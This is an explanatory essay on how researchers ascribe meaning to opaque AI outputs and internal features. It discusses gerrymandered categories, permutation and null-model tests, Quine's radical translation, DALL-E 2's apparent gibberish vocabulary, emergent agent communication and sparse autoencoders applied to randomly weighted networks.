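# Gerrymandered categories and statistical artefacts in assigning meaning to opaque AI outputs

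## How repeated trials are used to give meaning to opaque outputs

Content ascription is the practice of saying what an output or internal state of a system is about. This is easy for many AI outputs, because they are English sentences or labelled numbers. Other outputs are opaque, such as strings of letters that belong to no known language, signals that two trained programs send each other, or the numbers that pass between the parts of a neural network (a program made up of many small calculating units whose settings come from training on examples). An interpreter has no dictionary for these outputs and no speaker to question, so the usual method is to run the system many times, sort the inputs and outputs into groups, and look for a group of inputs that regularly occurs with a group of outputs. But the interpreter chooses how to sort them, and some ways of sorting produce a good match even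 when the outputs refer to nothing.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) introduces the problem with the story of Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because a program called SmartCredit has given her the number 550. The bank can tell Lucie that 550 is a credit score. If she asks what makes it mean that, part of the bank's answer is that the program's designers trained it on millions of old cases until its numbers came close to those that human credit assessors had assigned. When an output is opaque, nobody can say even what it means, so an interpreter has to infer its meaning from the pattern of inputs and outputs.

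### An invented example

Suppose a system receives a picture and returns a short string such as *vokt*, *vokka* or *serul*. The system and all the counts below are invented for illustration.

The interpreter first chooses the inputs, in this example 120 pictures, twenty each of herons, frogs, horses, teapots, ladders and bicycles. Each of these six narrow types of input is called a kind. The interpreter runs each picture through the system once and records the output, and each run with its output is one trial. The trials produce dozens of different strings, so the interpreter uses a clustering algorithm, which measures how much each pair of strings differs (for instance, by how many letters must be changed to turn one into the other) and groups similar strings together. Suppose it returns two groups, one of strings resembling *vokt* and one of strings resembling *serul*. Each group is called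 an output cluster, and the analysis treats all the outputs in it as the same.

Next, the interpreter divides the inputs into categories (the input partition). Herons, frogs and horses go under "animals", and the other three kinds under "manufactured objects". The interpreter then cross-tabulates the trials by counting how many fall under each combination of input category and output cluster.

| Pictures | Category | *vokt* cluster | *serul* cluster |
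|---|---|---|---|
| Herons | animal | 17 | 3 |
| Frogs | animal | 15 | 5 |
| Horses | animal | 14 | 6 |
| Teapots | manufactured object | 12 | 8 |
| Ladders | manufactured object | 4 | 16 |
| Bicycles | manufactured object | 3 | 17 |
| All animals | | 46 | 14 |
| All manufactured objects | | 19 | 41 |

What remains is to name the category that goes with each cluster. Most animal pictures led to *vokt* strings and most pictures of manufactured objects to *serul* strings, so the interpreter writes down that *vokt* strings mean "animal" and *serul* strings mean "manufactured object". The agreement score is the share of trials in which the output cluster is the one that the ascribed meaning predicts:

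(46 + 41) / 120 = 87 / 120 = 72.5%

If the strings were unrelated to the pictures, the score would average 50% when the interpreter chose the names in advance. It would average about 54% when the interpreter chose them after seeing the table, because he or she would then always pick the better of the two possible pairings.

The interpreter makes three choices, each of which can mislead. The first is where to draw the categories. Teapots mostly produced *vokt* strings, so redrawing the categories as "animals or teapots" and "ladders or bicycles" raises the score to 75.8% without another trial. A category drawn this way, to fit results already seen, is a gerrymandered category. The second choice is how to cluster the strings, since an algorithm set to find two groups will return two groups even if the strings shade into one another without a gap. The third is how many trials to run, since an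 interpreter who continues until the score looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky run.

### Testing a match against chance

A score of 72.5% looks high. To measure how surprising it is, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, usually that the effect in question is zero. Here, it is that the strings are unrelated to the categories of the pictures. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. We can find it with a permutation test, which keeps the same 120 pictures and 120 strings but repeatedly shuffles how they are paired, recomputing the score each time. Roughly one shuffle in a million would match the cluster to the category as closely as the table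 does.

That p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings in every group. A mistake that matters more for content ascription is to overlook how the analysis was conducted. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value also depends on assumptions about this, for example that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. The partition with "animals or teapots" would get an even smaller p-value from the same shuffling, but that value would be worthless as it stands, because the partition was redrawn to fit the real data and not redrawn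 to fit each shuffled data set.

The false-positive rate, also called the type I error rate, is how often a test reports an effect when there is none. Researchers commonly report an effect when the p-value falls below 0.05. This cut-off, called the significance level, is meant to limit the false-positive rate to 5%, so an interpreter who applied such a test to a hundred systems with meaningless outputs should expect up to about five apparent matches. As Lytsy and colleagues explain, the rate describes the procedure over many repetitions, not any single result. The 5% limit also holds only if the interpreter chose the analysis in advance.

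Shuffling is an easy test to pass, because it destroys every connection between picture and string, including connections that have nothing to do with meaning. A more demanding test is to run the same analysis on a null model, which is a system or data set that lacks the claimed meaning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends, as a straightforward case, a network with the same architecture as the one under study but with random weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Such a network has learned nothing, yet it still turns similar pictures into similar numbers, and its strings might separate frogs from ladders on shape or colour alone. If the randomised version of the picture system scored 70%, the trained version's 72.5% would be weak evidence that the strings reflect anything learned in training, even though the p-value from shuffling would still be one in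 a million. The paper regards cases like this, where a result is far above chance but only slightly above a randomised network's, as harder than those that more careful statistics can remove.

### Where interpreters apply the procedure

Output strings are the simplest object to interpret. The invented system resembles a real one, DALL-E 2, an image generator for which some gibberish prompts appeared to have stable meanings. Researchers have carried out the procedure more fully on messages between trained agents, programs that learn to act by trial and reward. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) had two neural networks play a guessing game. The sender received two pictures, with the target identified, and sent one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver was given the same pictures in random order and had to pick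 the target. The symbols had no meaning at the outset. The pictures showed 463 concepts, such as cat, apple and car, already sorted into 20 broader categories.

Once the networks had learned to play almost without error, the team grouped the objects by the symbol that the sender most often produced for them. They then computed the purity of the groups, which is the share of objects that belong to the majority category of their group. In one set-up, the sender used 58 symbols and purity was 46%, compared with 19% for a random assignment of symbols to objects. A sender with a different design used only two symbols, and its purity was 21%, compared with 6% by chance. The team inspected the groups and interpreted the two symbols as a noisy division into living and non-living things. Purity is similar to the agreement score in the invented example, because both involve using the data to choose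 a name for each cluster. The comparison with random assignment shows that the symbols matched the human categories better than chance, but the interpretation of the two symbols as "living" and "non-living" is based only on inspection.

Repeated trials are also used to give meaning to single neurons. A neuron in an artificial network applies a mathematical function to a list of numbers and passes on the result, which is its activation for that input. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit, reads off the number 13,483 and asks what it indicates about her. The bank replies that no single neuron's number means anything by itself. Interpreters of neural networks are often more hopeful. They show the network many inputs and note which ones make the neuron respond. Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*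 that if a neuron typically fires for cats, this suggests that it represents cats.

Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce another network's activations by passing them through a middle layer in which only a few units can be active at a time. Researchers treat each unit in that layer as a candidate feature and interpret it by the inputs that activate it. Chalmers describes an autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million such units, of which around 100 were active at a time. One responded especially to texts and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. The autoencoder takes the place of the clustering algorithm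 here, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experimenter's settings affect how many features it finds and how fine-grained they are.

### Correlation, use and meaning

"*Vokt* strings go with animals" could support three increasingly strong claims: that the output correlates with the category, that the system uses the output to carry information about the category, and that the output means the category. The agreement score measures correlation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between the quantity measured and the one the claim is about as a separate kind of failure, and assigning meaning based on an agreement score alone is open to this criticism.

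*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defines correlation in the broad sense through mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise on learning the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. The mutual information between the cluster and the category in the table is about 0.15 bits, where a perfect match would give one bit, the surprise of a fair coin toss. Any value above zero counts as correlation, and almost everything correlates with something. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets and not the ink because its owner relies on it to navigate, and nothing the owner does involves the factory's ink.

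Outputs can correlate strongly with something and still have no effect on the receiver. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents to play simple games in which each could send the other a message before acting. In one scenario, an agent's messages gave information about what it would do next, so an observer would have taken them for announcements, but they had no effect on the other agent. The team calls a dependence between an agent's messages and its own observations or actions positive signaling, and an effect of messages on the receiver's behaviour positive listening. Most measures in use at the time detected only signaling. To detect listening, one has to intervene by changing the message while holding the rest of the situation fixed, and see whether the receiver's choice of action changes. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent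 Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) accepts this point, since a receiver may ignore even a very informative message. The objection does not apply to the guessing game of Lazaridou and colleagues, because the receiver had no other way of knowing which picture was the target.

The same kind of intervention works inside a single network. When researchers amplified the activity of the Golden Gate Bridge unit, Claude brought up the bridge obsessively in its answers. Chalmers also cites a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers changed its activity pattern for a black tile on a certain square to the pattern for a white tile, and its moves became more appropriate to a white tile. Chalmers grants that correlations are easy to find and regards interventions as a way to strengthen the case. The matching experiment for the picture system would need another program that acts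 on the strings. Without one, there is a correlation, but the strings have no effects to test.

Meaning also requires the possibility of error. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a component of a network represents a property: it bears information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the component could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding's example is a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the error by saying that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if some state of the model can misrepresent a word. Chalmers doubts that the misrepresentation criterion helps determine what a state means, and treats it as a condition that any adequate theory of meaning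 must meet.

In the table, fourteen animal pictures produced *serul* strings. If we are only measuring correlation, those trials are scatter. But if *serul* means "manufactured object", they are mistakes, and so are the twelve teapot trials that produced *vokt* strings. If the interpreter had instead decided that *vokt* means "thing with a rounded body", the teapot trials would count as correct. The counts are the same on both readings, so no one can tell from the agreement score which trials were errors until someone has settled what the strings mean.

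There are three views on how to interpret such a match. One is that a stable link between outputs and a category is good evidence that the outputs mean the category, even if the strings look like gibberish. A sceptical view, close to that of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treats the link as a product of the analysis until it is shown to be stronger than a suitable null model would predict. A third view is that a category that looks gerrymandered to a human may be the system's own. It would then be an example of what Cappelen and Dever call alien content, which human language does not or cannot express.

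## The case for reading meaning from consistent outputs

The first view treats interpreting a machine's outputs as an ordinary case of translation. People have worked out unknown languages without a dictionary or an interpreter, using only evidence of which sounds speakers made in which circumstances. A defender of this view can argue that if such evidence is enough for a human language, it should be enough for *vokt* and *serul*. On this view, there is nothing more to reference than regular use, so anyone who finds a regularity that holds in new uses has found reference as it appears to an observer.

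### What a field linguist has to go on

The argument goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist translating the language of a people with no earlier contact with outsiders, a task he called radical translation. The linguist's only objective data are what strikes the speaker's senses and how the speaker visibly behaves. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation to test in further cases.

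Listening alone is a poor way to test what a word means. Suppose a language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker volunteers only one of them at a time, so the linguist never records two for the same occasion and can't tell from the notes whether a speaker who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". To find out, the linguist has to choose situations, say the words to the speaker, and record whether the speaker assents or dissents.

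Quine's linguist hears "Evet" and "Yok" in reply to questions and suspects that they mean "yes" and "no", but at first can only guess which is which. The linguist can test the guess by repeating the speaker's own statements back, since the more frequent reply is probably "yes". Evidence can then build up for a general law that the speaker assents to "Gavagai?" in just those situations in which an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?", and likewise for dissent.

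Quine also wanted to know whether the rabbit causes the assent. A speaker who believes that someone is away tracking a giraffe will assent to a sentence saying so all day, whatever is in view. If the linguist gets an answer, suddenly presents a rabbit, asks again and gets the opposite answer, the rabbit probably caused the change. Lowe and colleagues used the same logic when they changed an agent's message and watched whether the receiver acted differently.

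In a later book, *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine wrote that this method of query and assent gives the linguist the advantage that an experimental science such as physics has over an observational one such as astronomy. He also argued that native speakers never had better evidence than the linguist has, because each of us learned our first language by watching how other people spoke and by having our own attempts encouraged or corrected. He concluded that linguistic meaning contains nothing that observable behaviour could not reveal. He accepted that this was behaviourism, and replied that linguistics has no alternative.

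According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Donald Davidson's related project of radical interpretation concerned what knowledge would be enough to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without assuming facts about meaning. Davidson's answer was a theory of the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true, based on which sentences the speaker holds true in which circumstances.

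The two philosophers disagreed about where to locate the circumstances. Quine placed them at the speaker's sensory receptors. At a conference in 1986, Davidson proposed placing them in the nearest shared cause of the speaker's and interpreter's behaviour, such as the rabbit itself. An interpreter of a machine faces a similar choice, because a string that goes with pictures of herons also goes with certain patterns of pixels. Interpreting *vokt* as "animal" follows Davidson by linking the string to what the pictures show.

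Quine believed that regularities leave some questions of meaning unsettled. A speaker would give the same answers whether "gavagai" applied to rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit or to undetached rabbit parts, or named the property of rabbithood. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and a part of it. The problem also arises in familiar languages. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that nothing can ever settle which specific objects a speaker means even by "rabbit", "tree" or "rock".

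This weakens the first view less than it may seem to, because only the reference of the word "gavagai" remains undetermined. The whole utterance "Gavagai" still matches the whole utterance "Rabbit", in that both are correct when a rabbit is there. So a careful defender will claim that a *vokt* string as a whole signals that an animal is present, and will leave open whether any part of it names animals. The defender can add that if indeterminacy does not stop us from saying that English words have meanings, it should not stop us from saying that machine outputs do.

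But the method works best for sentences that depend on what is in front of the speaker. Quine's counterexample is "Bachelor", because the occasions on which a speaker assents to it have no visible trait in common that a linguist could use to predict the next one. The method also depends on an informant who can say no as well as yes, which mattered in the best-known attempt to translate a machine's gibberish.

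### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, generated pictures from written prompts. When users asked for a picture with writing in it, the writing was often gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, claimed that this gibberish was not random. They could not inspect the program's inner workings and could only send it prompts.

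They began with the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." DALL-E 2 drew a picture with unreadable subtitles, and they entered words from these as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They suggested that the farmers were talking about birds that interfered with their vegetables. Another run of the farmers prompt gave the text "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs or pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. From a picture of two whales talking about food, they took the text "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced seafood.

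They then used the strings in new prompts. A request for a cartoon "apoploe vesrreaitais" produced cartoon birds. The prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced birds eating bugs, though only in some of the images. This result is the study's best support for the first view, because the two researchers had composed a sentence from the supposed vocabulary and sometimes got the picture their translation predicted.

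Other new uses went less well. When Daras and Dimakis asked for the bird string in a range of artistic styles, DALL-E 2 sometimes drew flying insects, and they described the concept shared across styles as "something that flies". As with the teapots in the invented example, the pictures alone do not show whether the insects were mistakes. But the translation had changed to fit the results, so the fit is less impressive.

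Daras and Dimakis called the bird string much more robust than the bug string, but they did not report how many times they tried it or how many images showed birds. The news article *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* noted that birds and other flying creatures appeared in most of "an unspecified number of attempts". Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that their method did not always work, that the printed text sometimes led only to random images, and that finding robust strings was hard and took a lot of experimentation. Anyone who tries enough strings will find some that look consistent by chance, so a reader needs to know how many strings failed before judging the ones that worked.

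Critics soon distinguished two claims. The first is that the bird string reliably produces birds when used as a prompt. The second is that the string already meant "birds" when it appeared in the farmers' subtitles. The critics attacked the second claim, which is the only one about the meaning of an output.

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, argued that a word in a real language should keep its meaning from one prompt to the next. He tested this by adding "3d render" to the bug string and got sea-related things, as Sankaran (2022) reported in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange 'secret language,' research suggests*. Hilton thought Daras and Dimakis had been lucky with the whales. But he granted that the bird string gave birds every time, and that there was "for sure something to this". His best guess, quoted in Vice's *Image-Generating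 AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, was random chance, or possibly that the string looked like the two-part Latin name of a species.

Daras responded to the charge that his results were luck with another example. A picture of two men talking about soccer contained the word "tiboer", which, he wrote, produced images of sports about four times out of ten when used as a prompt. That rate is hard to assess without knowing how often an arbitrary string produces images of sports, or how many strings he had tried before this one.

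The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) agreed that the bird string was not a hoax but called its connection with the printed text spurious. On his account, DALL-E 2 pieced together letters and parts of letters but could not spell consistently, so the "secret words" came out differently every time. Any string entered as a prompt maps to a point in the model's embedding space, a many-dimensional space where similar things lie close together. A random string can consistently produce birds if it happens to land near them.

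An informal experiment in AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* supports Bach. The blog's author entered "wltlttf", a garbled string from a much older program that invented names for paint colours, and it also produced a crisp and identifiable set of images. Consistent images therefore do not show that a string came from a hidden vocabulary. The author still suspected that the printed text was not entirely random, because "Te at Ecnge", from a picture of tea leaves, produced pictures of tea and one of a stork. However, that string nearly contains the word "tea", so no secret language is needed to explain the result.

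DALL-E 2 used a network called CLIP, whose text encoder turns a prompt into a list of numbers that guides the drawing. Daras and Dimakis suspected that the string "Apoploe vesrreaitais" worked because its numbers were close to those for "bird". That would make the string an adversarial example, meaning an input that looks meaningless or harmless to people but gets a specific response from a network.

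Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offered a more specific explanation. CLIP splits words into shorter pieces called tokens. The first word of the bird string, "Apoploe", contains the tokens "apo" and "plo", which also begin *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of two bird families. Millière thought these shared tokens might at least partly explain the association. He also noted that most of the gibberish in DALL-E 2's pictures was not reliably tied to any concept.

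If pieces of words carry associations, new words built from them should produce predictable images, and Millière invented some that did. He joined pieces of the words for "bugs" in several European languages into "insekafetti", and DALL-E 2 drew bugs. The invented place name "Woldenbüchel" produced scenes that looked like a German or Austrian village. He described the sample images for his hybrid words as highly consistent and said he had not picked out the best ones, though he gave no success rates. Some of the words failed in DALL-E mini, which has a different design and training data. One that produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 produced mushrooms in DALL-E mini.

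Millière's experiment is better evidence for the first view than the original study. He started from an idea of why certain strings go with certain pictures, used it to make up strings that had never appeared in DALL-E 2's images, and got the pictures he expected. His results also make the bird string less mysterious, because CLIP may have learned to associate the string's pieces with pictures of birds, much as it did with the word "bird". But they support only the claim about prompts, not the claim that the farmers' subtitles were about birds.

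DALL-E 2 was also a poor informant by Quine's standards. Quine's linguist learns as much from "no" as from "yes", so a speaker who answered "yes" to every question would be no use. *Do AI systems really have their own secret language*, in The Conversation, observed that DALL-E 2 could not indicate that it did not understand a prompt and would always draw something. Meaningless and meaningful strings both produced pictures, and people had to decide whether the pictures had something in common.

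### A dictionary tested on the agents that use it

Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, provide stronger evidence for the first view. They trained pairs of agents to play a guessing game similar to Lazaridou and colleagues' game, but with numbers in place of pictures. The main version uses a sequence of sixty integers in random order, one of which is the target. The sender sees only five consecutive places in the sequence, with the target blanked out, and sends a message of three symbols, each from an alphabet of 26. The receiver sees the whole sequence and has to pick the target from five candidate integers. Trained pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

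The sender does not know the target's value or its position in the sequence, so to send a useful message it has to describe where the target is relative to something else. Usually the blank is in the middle of the window. If the target is at or next to either end of the sequence, the window shifts and the off-centre blank reveals the target's position.

To find out what the messages meant, the team measured how strongly each message went with each circumstance, such as "the target is first in the sequence" or "15 is one place to the left of the target". They used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), a measure from computational linguistics. Let p(m) be the share of trials in which the sender sends message m, p(c) the share in which circumstance c holds, and p(m, c) the share in which both happen. Then:

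PMI(m, c) = log₂ [ p(m, c) / (p(m) × p(c)) ]

NPMI(m, c) = PMI(m, c) / (−log₂ p(m, c))

If the message and the circumstance are independent, p(m, c) equals p(m) × p(c), so the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and NPMI is 0. If each occurs only with the other, the three probabilities are equal and NPMI is 1. NPMI approaches −1 as the probability of their occurring together approaches 0. In the invented picture experiment, 65 of the 120 trials had a *vokt* string, 60 had an animal and 46 had both, which gives an NPMI of about 0.36.

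The normalised measure can give a high score for a rare event even when the message is an unreliable sign of it. Suppose the target comes first in 100 of 20,000 trials and the sender uses a certain message in all 100. If the sender never uses the message elsewhere, NPMI is 1. If it also uses the message in 100 other trials, so that the target comes first in only half of the trials with that message, NPMI is still about 0.87.

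Lipinski and colleagues turned these scores into a dictionary by keeping the pairs that scored above a threshold. They examined whole messages first, then parts. For the parts, they looked for symbols that went with a particular integer, then checked whether the rest of the message went with a position. In one pair of agents, the message 11-11-11 meant that the target came first. In another case, the symbols 0-2 stood for the integer 18 and an initial 7 indicated a position, so 7-0-2 meant the target was two places to the right of 18.

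So far this is only matching, though with a better measure than an agreement score. The team then tested the dictionary by using it to talk to the receivers. They picked a message from the dictionary, or built one from its parts, and constructed a sequence that the message would describe if the dictionary was right. They then gave the message to the receiver and checked whether the receiver picked the target.

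| Dictionary entry | Example of its meaning | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole message for a position near an end | The target is first in the sequence | 90% | 94% |
| Whole message for an integer and its place | 15 is one place to the left of the target | 36% | 37% |
| Part of a message for an integer, without a position | 18 is near the target | 22% | 28% |
| Parts for an integer and a position together | The target is two places to the right of 18 | 30% | 78% |
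| Guessing | | 20% | |

The entries for positions near the ends did very well. The receiver had no other clue to the target, so its success must have come from the messages, and the translations of those messages were close to right. But these entries made up only about 1% of the agents' messages, and they describe situations that are rare in the game.

The results for the combined parts varied widely, with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The 78% figure is the best result, not a typical one. The team found messages with a separate part for position in only about a quarter of the agent pairs. Lipinski and colleagues regard the rise from 22% to 30% when they added the position as proof that they had identified the position symbols correctly, but the results support this only for some pairs.

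They also tried different values for the threshold and for the number of integers a symbol could stand for, and kept those that gave the highest translation accuracy. This makes the reported figures somewhat too favourable. It could explain a difference as small as that between 22% and 20%, but it could not plausibly explain 90%.

The second row of the table shows why talking back is better evidence than matching. Those entries were included in the dictionary because message and circumstance occurred together often enough to pass the threshold. Each entry contains an integer and a place, which is all the receiver needs to find the target. If the translations were complete, the receiver should have done about as well as in normal play, but it was right 36% of the time at the best threshold the team could find. The messages carried some of the meaning the dictionary assigned to them, but much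 was missing or wrong, and the matching scores alone did not show how much.

Lipinski and colleagues suggest that some messages may depend on context, in the way that English speakers "pilot" a plane but not a car. Others may combine their parts by a more complicated rule than putting them side by side. Either would be difficult to detect by counting the sender's messages, because the sender produces only one per trial and the record does not show which others the receiver would have accepted. Quine's linguist had the same problem with "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Researchers can choose the message and the situation themselves, which lets them try combinations that the sender may never have produced.

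Talking back to the receiver also makes the test depend less on the measure used to build the dictionary. The team acknowledge that their NPMI calculation uses approximations that sometimes push scores outside the range from −1 to 1. Such an error might put a false entry in the dictionary, but it would not make the receiver pick the right integer.

Quine's indeterminacy still applies, because the message 11-11-11 might mean "the target is first" or "nothing stands to the left of the target", and a receiver would pick the same integer either way. Someone who reads meaning from consistent outputs can accept this, since Quine holds that the word "rabbit" is indeterminate in the same way.

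## The case for treating consistency as an artefact until a null model is beaten

A sceptic treats a match between an opaque machine's outputs and a set of categories as a product of the analysis until it beats a suitable null model, because whether the outputs mean anything is part of the question. Quine's linguist, by contrast, assumes that the speaker's words mean something and only has to find out what. The main support for the sceptic's policy comes from experiments in which researchers applied standard methods to systems that had learned nothing and still got plausible interpretations.

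### A dead fish and an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotional situations. It tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

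The paper recreates the effect with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the words of each sentence and extracted the principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. Some of these components correlated with the labels at p < 0.05. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. It predicted the labels of held-out sentences better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about films or feelings.

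The paper calls this the easy case because correcting for the number of tests removes the effect. The researchers left that correction out on purpose. It does not help in the harder cases, where a randomised network does about as well as the trained one, because the effect there is not due to chance. A random network still turns a given word into the same starting numbers every time, so a probe can learn that sentences containing the numbers for "dreadful" tend to be negative.

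*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an interpretation can fail. The most familiar is estimation error, where another sample of inputs would give a different result or the researcher did not correct for the number of tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. This would happen if an interpreter considered only "animal" and "manufactured object" as meanings for strings that vary with the picture's brightness. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations and treats this as evidence that the network computes the concept. The BERT demonstration combines estimation error with such a mismatch. Ordinary statistics deals with estimation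 error and null models expose many mismatches, but the paper presents non-identifiability as the deeper problem.

### A test against randomised networks

The proposed test is simple. The researcher picks a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the real network. He or she then builds a number of null networks, B, and repeats the whole analysis on each. If k of them score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is:

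p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Adding one to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the false-positive rate within the chosen limit, however small the number of null networks, B. But the p-value cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 with 20 null networks and about 0.0099 with 100.

Suppose the interpreter of the invented picture system builds 100 randomised versions of it, and nine of them have agreement scores of at least 72.5%. The p-value is then 10/101, or about 0.10, whereas shuffling the same data gave a p-value of about one in a million.

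*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks in each. In the first, probes classified 1,000 sentences from IMDb reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the randomised networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the randomised networks grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might have found a significant difference.

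The next task was to identify the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token in the network, and it is still there after passing through random layers.

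The trained network did pass the third test. Probes on a small language model, Pythia-160m, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For comparison, the researchers randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the typical variation among randomised networks. So training the layers added some information about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

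### Plausible explanations of random features

Unlike a probe, which looks for a property the researcher chose in advance, a sparse autoencoder looks for whatever features it can find. One might therefore expect it to find little in a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

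They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first used the model's random weights from before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a repeated token produced a different input each time.

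An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to explain by hand. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 from each autoencoder and had a large language model, Llama 3.1, read passages that activated each feature and write a short explanation. They scored the explanations by a method called fuzzing, in which the language model received an explanation and passages with some tokens marked. The marked tokens had activated the feature in some passages but not in others, and the model had to use the explanation to identify the correctly marked passages. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Like the agreement score, the fuzzing score measures how well an ascribed meaning predicts the feature's activity.

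For the largest model, the results of the trained version and the version with random weights overlapped, while the noise control, which used random inputs, stayed near chance. The random-weight versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The control shows that the scoring method can detect some failures, because features became hard to explain when the inputs were random, though they remained explainable when the weights were random.

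In the random models, one feature was active on the word "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. Its explanation began with "Nouns denoting people who train others", which fits only the tennis club passage. Another feature was active on "Stark" in passages about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Llama explained it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Both features were responding to a string of text, and the idea of authority came from Llama.

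A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a feature most strongly and computed how widely its activation was spread over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i, the entropy of the feature is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

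The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone does not make a feature abstract. But some features in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations, which set them apart from both the random versions and the control. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. They do not deny that autoencoders find learned features in trained models, only that a high average score proves it. Their experiments used one family of language models and one model to write the explanations.

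They cite two contrary results. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automatic scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones well, which fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on networks that had processed chess games and found considerably more meaningful structure in the trained networks than in the random ones.

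Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because of how concepts appear in the input. Language contains many concepts that each appear rarely, often alongside particular words. Useful chess concepts, such as a fork (one piece attacking two others at once), need not be rare. If they are right, a randomised network is harder to beat as a null model when the input already comes in meaningful pieces than when the network has to compute the concept.

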